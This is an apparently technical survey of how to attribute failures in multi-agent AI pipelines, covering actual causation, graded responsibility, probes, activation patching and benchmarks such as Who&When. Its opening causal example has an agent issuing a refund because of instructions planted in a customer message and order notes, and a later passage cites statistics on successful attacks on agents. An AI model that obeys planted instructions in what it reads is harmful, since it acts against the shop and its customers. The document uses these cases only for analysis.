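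The set W can be empty, and the second condition is then the ordinary but-for test applied to X. For example, lightning might strike a forest just as an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, the lightning and the match are each a cause. If either alone was enough, only the pair is a cause, and each event is part of that cause.

An agent may read two planted instructions to issue a refund, one in the customer's message and another in the order notes. If either instruction alone is enough to trigger the refund, the agent still issues it when only one is deleted. Deleting both stops the refund, so together they are the cause.

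In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. An event's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. A candidate who wins 6–5 would have lost if one supporter had switched sides, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. The eleven values sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

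Each planted instruction has a responsibility of 1/2 if either one alone would make the agent issue the refund, and 1 if the agent needs to read both. An engineer can therefore tell from the responsibility, but not from the equal Shapley split, whether deleting one instruction is enough to prevent the refund.

### When one fault forestalls another

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two situations in which the but-for test fails. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes operate at once, like two simultaneous fatal shots. In pre-emption, one cause prevents another from operating. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

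The order for two lamps could fail in the same way. Suppose the tool for cancelling a single item has a bug that makes it cancel the entire order. In the recorded run, the rewriter left out the white lamp, so the router chose the tool for whole orders and the buggy tool never ran. With a correct rewrite, the router would choose the single-item tool, which would cancel the white lamp anyway. The replacement test would therefore show no effect for the rewriter.

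Halpern's definition gives a more sensible answer. In the recorded run, the single-item tool did not cancel the white lamp. If the developer holds that fact fixed and corrects the rewrite, the lamp is not cancelled, so the bad rewrite is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the bug a cause, because the tool for whole orders cancelled the lamp. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, the rewrite has a responsibility of 1/2 and the bug has a responsibility of 0.

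The developer can run this test by supplying the correct rewrite and blocking the single-item tool from acting on the white lamp, as in the freezing tests used to separate direct and indirect effects. The result describes what happened to order 4417 but is a poor guide to repair, because it gives the bug a responsibility of zero even though the developer has to fix both the rewriter and the bug to save the white lamp.

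The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. A model that contains only the rewrite, the bug and the final order has no variable for which tool did the damage, so under that model the two faults are equal parts of one cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence and argue that people should debate which model represents the situation better.

Leaving out a variable can lead a method to attribute a loss to the wrong cause. Sharma tested a method that could change only the agent's actions, not the messages it received. Whenever messages caused the loss, the method attributed it to the agent, and these misattributed losses totaled $114,383.40. In the $28 episode, it reported that the agent should have shipped the goods at the first step, when the agent had no evidence of payment.

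### Graded responsibility in a working pipeline

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) applied Halpern's definition and graded responsibility to a pipeline that solves school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the task, three solvers work in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers, and a verifier checks the result. Du and Chen injected faults and confirmed the causes by replay. In 95% to 98% of the failures, the cause was a solver and the aggregator together, because the aggregator did not carry out a declared duty that would have prevented the failure.

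They compared several methods by how far their responsibility scores were from the true ones:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one component at a time | 0.408 |
| Graded causation without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Graded causation with duties | 0.170 |

The comparison favours Du and Chen's method because they used the same kind of graded causation and duties to define the true scores. Even so, graded causation alone did no better than changing one component at a time. The improvement came from the rules about what each agent ought to have done. When Du and Chen changed only these rules, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases, so a developer who uses such a method has to justify the rules as well as the experiment.

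### What logs can establish without re-execution

In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine Shapley values with causal discovery, which infers a causal diagram from recorded data. To rank agents, they multiply each agent's Shapley value by the improvement they predict if that agent had performed normally. To find the decisive step, they describe each step by features such as its complexity and timing, connect the steps using statistical independence tests, and estimate each step's effect on the failure without re-running anything.

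The researchers evaluated the method on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They compared it with three ways of asking GPT-4o to judge the logs:

| What the method had to name | Ma and colleagues | Best GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, automatically generated systems | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Agent, hand-built systems | 56.8% | 55.2% |
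| Step, automatically generated systems | 36.2% | 25.5% |
| Step, hand-built systems | 18.2% | 7.0% |

The method was clearly better at naming steps, but not at naming agents. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing. If the results come only from that tenth, they are based on about 18 runs, and a single run could change them by several percentage points.

The causal interpretation is also doubtful. Ma and colleagues build their diagram by reversing the direction of data flow between agents. But in their example, an agent that collects bad data causes a later agent's analysis to fail, so the cause and the data travel in the same direction. Reversing the arrows may still help the software search backwards from a failure, since step accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.1% without the reversal.

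Ma and colleagues then tested repairs on 50 failed runs. GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method had identified as the cause, and the agents continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random modification. These re-executions are evidence that the repairs helped, but they do not show how much the diagnosis contributed, because a targeted rewrite by GPT-4o may beat a random modification even at the wrong step. A better control would have had GPT-4o repair a randomly chosen step in the same way.

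Causal discovery from logs also requires strong assumptions. The theoretical guarantee in Ma and colleagues' paper requires, among other things, "faithfulness", which means that variables connected by cause and effect also show a statistical association. Interactions between causes can violate this assumption. Suppose two steps each pick euros or dollars at random with equal odds, and a run fails exactly when their choices differ. Half the runs fail whichever currency the first step picks, so its choice shows no association with failure. The same is true of the second step, even though the two choices together predict the outcome.

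A developer can still learn how errors combine from the logs of many runs. In the example with two decisions, 42% of fresh runs contain exactly one error. Those runs succeed if failure needs both errors and fail if either is enough. This inference works if the developer can recognise the errors and no hidden factor, such as an unusually hard task, affects both the decisions and the outcome. A single log in which both decisions went wrong isn't enough, because the run would fail in either case.

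Even good data on failure rates may give only a range for the probability that an event was necessary for a particular failure. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives limits on this probability. For example, suppose 80 of 100 runs fail when the rewriter omits an item, and 40 of the same runs would fail without the omission. Of the 60 runs that would succeed without the omission, at most 20 also succeeded with it, so the omission was necessary for between 40 and 60 of the 80 failures. The probability that it was necessary for any one failure is therefore between 50% and 75%. If the omission never turns a failure into a success, the probability is exactly 50%.

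Logs can also reflect a benchmark's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the figure was not evidence that service responses were more dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that does not rerun each failure if its developers had reported its uncertainty and tested it on representative cases whose causes were confirmed by intervention. The step accuracies of Ma and colleagues do not meet that standard, because they measure agreement with human labels.

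## Probing a model's internal states compared with changing them

The tests so far replace text, such as a rewrite, a plan or an agent's action. A developer who has a model's weights can also look inside a single call to it. For every token in the text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to produce the output.

Suppose the planner in the shop's pipeline receives a correct rewrite, "Cancel the blue lamp in order 4417 and keep the white lamp", and still plans to cancel the whole order. The planner's activations may never have represented the instruction to keep a lamp, or they may have represented it but later layers didn't use it. Replacing the plan with a reference output would show that the planner's mistake mattered, but not which explanation is correct.

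### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for the planner, the developer runs the planner on several thousand requests, half of which ask to keep an item, and saves the activations at one layer. The developer then trains the classifier to predict from these activations whether a request asks to keep an item, and tests it on new requests. This doesn't change the planner. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the property can be decoded from that layer.

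Some of that accuracy may come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

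A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about ELMo because that probe is worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one ranks higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

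*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the use of control tasks for this. A control task gives a word the same tag every time it appears, so the best probe for it only memorises each word's tag. No real language task would reward this, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

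### Decodable but irrelevant

Even with a good baseline, a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the models only on past-tense examples, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past tense from present.

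Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to predict tense from a model's internal states. With one type of model, the probe was right 82.79% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% of the time when the model had trained on the same number of ordinary examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for this type of model fell to between 61% and 64%, but was still about the same whether or not tense had been useful.

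They also built an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and probes could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the answer. These were small models of an older design, but the same reasoning applies to any model. A probe on the planner might succeed only because the activations reflect that the word "keep" appeared in the request.

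### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property, by deleting the property from the model's activations and measuring how much its predictions worsened. The researchers studied BERT, a Google model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

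Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
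| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe detected phrase endings easily, but removing that information from the model's internal states did no harm. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing them caused the largest drop in the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they tested, but six is too few to rule one out.

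The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. To remove grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random dimensions lowered performance almost as much. The comparison for the 12 parts of speech is more convincing because the random control lowered performance by only about four points.

The phrase result is also limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting, which made the task easy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. So removal tests only whether a property matters at one place in the model and for one task.

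### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run instead of deleting part of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with famous landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one internal part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that part's activation with the saved one.
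3. Let the later layers run as usual and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably helps recall where a landmark is. The researcher then repeats the test for the other parts, typically attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately.

A single answer is a crude measure, so researchers often use the difference between the model's raw scores for the two candidate answers. They can then express the result as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

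(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here the clean run is about the Eiffel Tower, and the corrupted run is about the Colosseum. If "Paris" leads by 5 points in the clean run, trails by 3 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 after the patch, the patch has closed half the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that this fraction can fall outside the range 0 to 1, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the other way.

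Patching works like component replacement on a smaller scale. Nobody could write a correct activation by hand, so the developer copies one from a second run. The two runs need prompts that differ only in the respect under study. For the planner, the second prompt might reword the same request in a way that leads to a correct plan. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that the test identifies where information becomes causally effective while the model runs. That part of the model may only be passing the information on.

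### Mediation analysis of gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the mathematics of direct and indirect effects into this work in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model continued with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

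Let X be 0 for the nurse and 1 for the man, M the activation of a neuron or attention head, and Y the ratio of "he" to "she". The effects are those from the help desk example, except that Vig and colleagues divide each by the baseline:

- TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]
- NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]
- NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]

The total effect for this prompt is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt and use an activation patch to give the neuron the value it had for "man". They read the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling words, so random draws do not affect the comparison.

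The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could complete in a stereotypical or anti-stereotypical way. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144. The other 134 were not necessarily inactive, because many heads counteracted the effect and the 10 only had to match the net effect of all 144.

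In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues applied the same approach to factual knowledge. They added random noise to a prompt's word vectors so that the model could no longer recall the answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time. They called this causal tracing and used the results to choose which weights to edit, though a location that matters for recall need not be the best one to edit.

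### Patching in two directions

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run. A researcher can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two methods measure different effects.

In the help desk example, restoring an activation corresponds to the gain of 0.28 from improving only the ranking, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE). Corrupting an activation corresponds to the loss of 0.42, which includes the interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "NIE" for this loss instead, so NIE values from different papers may not be comparable.

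One experiment compared restoring a component with corrupting it, using a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Restoring the most important name mover in a corrupted run raised the score difference between the names by 2.58. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, and its rank fell from first to twelfth.

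The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone had almost no effect, because later heads also depend on information from the other name-detecting heads, but corrupting one did clear damage. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss some heads.

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. On a task about comparing years, where the prompts differed more, it was as low as 0.10 in the largest GPT-2 model. But similar prompts are not always better. When the researchers only swapped the names, corrupting single heads did not identify several heads that detect repetition, because the swapped prompt also contains a repetition.

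### Backup parts

Disabling one part of a model may have little effect because another takes over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. They also found this in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

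The name task has such backups. One head contributed 0.05 to the score difference in the intact model and 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers. But three of the four heads that earlier work described as most like the name movers contributed about the same before and after, so a head's label is not reliable evidence that it serves as a backup.

Disabling more parts of a model can do less damage. Disabling the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Without the circuit, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

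Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one part at a time generally can't establish whether an effect measured in an intact model still holds after another part has changed. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output is a linear function of A's. Patching A changes B's output too, but keeps it on the line relating it to A's, while patching B leaves A at its original value. The data will therefore never include an interaction that appears only when A has changed and B is off that line.

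The remedy is to change A and then measure the score twice, once with B's original output and once with a replacement. Kadu and colleagues did this for a name mover and an earlier head that influences it. Changing the earlier head shifted the name mover's effect very little, by a median across runs of 2.62% of its usual size. The finding held on 24 new prompts, although the researchers still call it exploratory.

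This is consistent with the strong interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. For instance, disabling the same kind of earlier head halved the effect of two other heads that promote the wrong name. There, the later heads computed new outputs from their changed inputs. Kadu and colleagues set the later head's output themselves, so they tested only whether the rest of the model responded to that output in the same way. The two experiments differ much as worlds A and B do in the customer service pipeline.

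### Activations that no prompt would produce

Patching can also put a model in a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two runs produce activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first run with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to almost any shape and report activations outside the normal region with three common intervention methods.

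When a patch produces an unusual activation, Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from "pernicious" cases. The patch is harmless if the unusual part of the activation does not affect later layers. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, because that pathway may then produce the expected answer.

Makelov and colleagues had already described such a route. Many researchers patch a single direction within an activation, hoping to isolate one concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect any later layer. The second can change the answer but is zero for both prompts. If run A is at (1, 0) and run B is at (−1, 0), replacing B's whole activation with A's doesn't change the output, since the second coordinate stays at zero.

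Patching only along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, moves B by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The second coordinate becomes 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes. The diagonal seems to encode the concept, although the model never used it that way.

The problem is most likely when an algorithm searches for a direction that has the desired effect. Makelov and colleagues used one such algorithm, distributed alignment search, on the name task. It found a convincing direction in an MLP layer, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. It also found a genuine direction elsewhere in the model, which they confirmed with further experiments.

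Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the original definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether researchers can detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching the pathways off showed which patches depended on them. The paper tested an obvious warning sign, a patched activation's distance from normal ones. On a task about pronouns, the two most common measures of this distance did worse than chance at spotting patches that gave the right answer through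 a planted pathway.

Liu and Chen's own test examines the later layers instead. It restricts each neuron to the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test worked well when the hidden pathway drove single neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

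In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search excluded the directions known to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, because the test often misses unusual combinations. The results suggest that ordinary patches are fairly safe in the models tested and that optimised searches need extra checks.

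*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that disabling the part destroys it, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

### Searching for sets of parts

If parts interact, a researcher would ideally test them in combination, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten heads from 144. Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts, either taking the heads with the largest individual effects or building up a set by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the set's combined effect.

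Yan and colleagues replace this search with gradual optimisation. Every head gets a setting between 0, which leaves its activation unchanged, and 1, which replaces it completely. The algorithm adjusts all the settings together to increase the effect, while a growing penalty pushes them towards exactly 0 or 1 and keeps the set of replaced heads small.

They compared the methods on a medium-sized GPT-2 model. The effects in the table are for a tenth of the heads, but the 357 minutes is the time that adding one head at a time took to reach 40% of them:

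| Method | Effect on gender bias | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest individual effects | 0.191 | 2.8 minutes |
| Adding one head at a time | 0.208 | 357 minutes |
| Gradual optimisation | 0.203 | 1.6 minutes |

The individual ranking did poorly in a newer model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Increasing the selection from 10% to 40% of the heads lowered the effect from 0.450 to 0.366. Gradual optimisation raised it from 0.366 to 2.449. The increase may reflect a real joint effect of the heads. But replacing so many activations together may also create an off-support state, and an algorithm that maximises the effect could favour such states.

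Most of these patching experiments measure a choice between two words or short continuations. A planner in a working pipeline writes several sentences, and an error may develop over many tokens. A developer would therefore first have to find the word where the plan goes wrong.

### What probes do better

Probing takes much less computation than patching. One run of the model provides the activations of every layer, and a linear probe adds almost no computation. Patching each of 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, takes 144,000 patched runs in each direction.

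A probe can also read the planner's activations during a live order, without a re-run, and raise an alarm before the tool cancels anything. This works even if the planner doesn't use the property the probe detects, as long as the probe's reading predicts errors. The developer should test the probe again after changing the prompt or the model, because its readings may no longer predict errors.

Probes can also suggest where to intervene. Elazar and colleagues make probing the first step of their method because removing a property that no probe can find is pointless. Ravichander and colleagues note that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If a probe can read "keep the white lamp" from the planner's middle layers but not from its last ones, the developer can start patching between them. If no probe finds it anywhere, it may be better to try clearer wording in the rewrite,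 although a more complex probe might still find it.

A developer cannot probe or change a model's internal states when the provider offers only text input and output, as with the gpt-4o-mini model in Yoon and Kim's pipeline. Of the three methods, the developer can then use only component replacement.

| | Probe | Activation patch | Component replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can a classifier read this property from the activations? | Does this internal part carry the difference between two prompts? | Would a better output from this component improve the result? |
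| Access needed | Activations and labelled examples | Activations that the developer can overwrite, and matched prompts | Text outputs that the developer can overwrite, and a reference output |
| Cost | One run per example, plus training a small classifier | One run per internal part and pair of prompts | Repeated runs of all later components |
| Main error | Treating a property as a cause when the model does not use it | Missing parts that have backups, or crediting a pathway that the model does not normally use | Blaming a component for an earlier error that the reference output also corrects |

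## Naming the faulty step from a transcript alone

The most common way to diagnose a failed agent run is to have a language model read the finished transcript and name the agent and the step that caused the failure. This resembles probing, except that it works on text. It can take as little as one model call, and it needs no reference output, simulator or saved state.

### The Who&When benchmark

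Researchers usually measure how well a model can find the faulty step in a transcript with Who&When, the 2025 collection of 184 failed runs on which Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested causal discovery. Automatically generated agent teams produced 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps, and hand-built teams produced the other 58, which average about 52. The model has to name the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed.

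That definition is counterfactual, but several annotators labelled each transcript by reading it, choosing the step they thought met the definition and settling their differences by discussion.

The standard methods have a model read the whole transcript at once, go through it step by step until it finds the decisive error, or repeatedly decide which half contains the error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the benchmark's original step accuracies as 25.5% on the automatically generated runs and 8.8% on the hand-built ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built runs from 6% to 24% by changing the prompt to number the steps and include a short reminder of the annotators' guidance.

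Some of the best current results come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, who compared their own method with seven others on all 184 runs. The table gives the range across three models from 2026:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% |
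| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 55.4–57.1% |

When a model reads the whole transcript at once, it often names the step just before or after the faulty one. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, saw a similar pattern and think models confuse the step that introduces an error with neighbouring steps that pass it on. Miscounting could also explain some of these misses, since numbering the steps helped GPT-4o a lot.

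Jiang and colleagues ran their method with five recent models and found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its accuracy. Kimi K3 was the most accurate of the five on the hand-built runs, at 31.0%, and the least accurate on the automatically generated ones, at 39.7%.

Naagarajan and Streif compare such figures with rules that ignore the transcript's content. Always naming the second step is right for 26.0% of the automatically generated runs, slightly more than the best original result. Always naming the ninth is right for 13.4% of the hand-built runs. Together, these two rules would be right for about 22% of the 184 runs, better than a model from 2026 that reads the whole transcript at once. DeFA's 52.7% is too far above 22% for position alone to explain it. Naagarajan and Streif also checked ten published results against simpler rules, such as always naming the first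 or last step, and six of the results were clearly better than those rules.

### Why the labels are contested

A low score can also mean the label is wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When runs on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. GPT-4o named the labelled step in 44% of the certain cases and 24% of the uncertain ones. The figures for GPT-5 were 53% and 7%.

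They found three reasons for the uncertainty, and some runs had more than one:

- In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and its own mistakes. In one run they tried to reach a web page by scrolling, then tried again with a calendar, and made four attempts in all. Correcting any of several steps might have rescued such a run.
- In five runs, two agents shared the fault. A coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
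- In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

The sample is small, and the review began by comparing the models' answers with the labels, so disagreement with a model may have made some labels look more doubtful. That would exaggerate the difference in accuracy. But Who&When's own annotators initially disagreed in about 20% of cases, and other data also suggest that a single label is often not enough. TRAIL is a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif counted an average of four errors per run in it, and 81% of the runs had more than one.

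People can agree when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorts failed software engineering runs by type of cause, and its annotators reached an agreement of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When the last step is the label

Naagarajan and Streif tried to replace human labels with a mechanical test. Their collection, SILENT-Bench, contains customer service runs from τ-bench that failed without an error message. After each step of a failed run, they apply the correct actions to the shop's database and check whether it can still reach the right final state. The decisive step is the first change that makes that state unreachable.

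Naagarajan and Streif found such a step in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%). The agent had usually done nothing irreversible but had stopped too early, for example by handing the customer to a human without changing the reservation. For these runs, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end.

This makes the last step a good guess for some agents. In a related set of runs, always naming the last step was right 67% of the time for a large Llama model on airline tasks, 88% for a small one on the same tasks and 96% for the small one on retail tasks. For two other agents, it was right 15% and 41% of the time. On the 38 failures in this set with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

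Language model judges did worse than the last-step rule on the three Llama sets, partly because they used a different definition of the decisive step. On longer runs by the large Llama model, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, presumably because it was searching for an early cause. Mistral Small, an open model, improved from 41% to 85% on the small Llama's airline runs once the prompt explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, so its earlier low score was mostly due to the difference in definitions.

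The mechanical definition also differs from Who&When's. It picks out the point of no return, which can come well after the mistake that led to it. Under it, the faulty step for order 4417 would be the call to the cancellation tool, although the rewriter caused the failure. A run with no point of no return can still have a decisive step in Who&When's sense, because an agent prevented from giving up might finish the task. So the 66 cases don't show that the other 530 failures had no correctable step. Testing that would have required replacing steps and letting the agent continue.

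The share of failures with a point of no return also varies widely. It was 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks and 8% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The coding agent's share rose to 52% when a failure counted as recoverable only if the reference patch could still be applied to the code, whether or not the tests then passed.

### Planted errors and the traces they leave

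Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, plants an error at the next step and lets the agent continue. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video. According to *ReCast* (2026), a method that learns to recognise faulty steps from such data, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs in which the planted error turned success into failure.

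These labels rest on an intervention, which is an improvement. But Canale and Soulis note that none of the earlier work they review reports a placebo comparison. When Luan and colleagues repeated successful runs with nothing changed, about half failed. If the agents in Who&When Pro are anywhere near as unstable, some of its runs would have failed even without the planted error.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a different problem. They trained a classifier to pick the step most likely to be faulty, using only the word counts of each step. The classifier scores each step without access to the task or the other steps. It should do badly, because many errors are visible only when a step is compared with the rest of the run. In one run, for example, an agent declares a book ready to be put away, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

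Who&When Pro includes two text systems that record the agent's reasoning. Given only this reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system, ALFAgent, and in 95% of the 3,276 runs of the other, smolagents. Given entire ALFAgent transcripts, GPT-4.1 found the error in 59% of runs.

ALFAgent's runs also contain a cue to the faulty step that requires no reading. After the planted error, the agent continues without recording any reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small open models on these labels, and both then scored almost 100%. To test whether the models had learned the cue, the researchers had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error, leaving the error where it was.

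| Judge | Accuracy before | Points lost when reasoning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 57.2% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8% | 4 |

The same text lowered the word classifier's score by 9 points, and that classifier can't detect where reasoning stops. The trained models had therefore mostly learned to detect where the reasoning ended. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one of them, and it would probably have failed on real runs.

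The word classifier's success is harder to interpret. The planted step may contain traces of the instruction that caused the error, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it without context. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

The AFTraj benchmark mixes 108 planted errors with 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that reads only the current turn each get 50.3% of the failures right. But the classifier finds 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 finds 48% and 55%, so they tie only because of the benchmark's mix of the two types. Some of the gap between planted and natural failures may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test set was planted.

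The choice of score can have a similar effect. On Aegis, where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer must name the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent is correct 1.5% of the time, while GPT-4.1 is correct 20.7% of the time.

### What the transcript leaves out

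Even a perfect reader is limited to what the transcript contains, which is the call the model wrote and not the call the tool received. The two can differ because several layers of software usually sit between the model and the tool, and any of them can alter the call.

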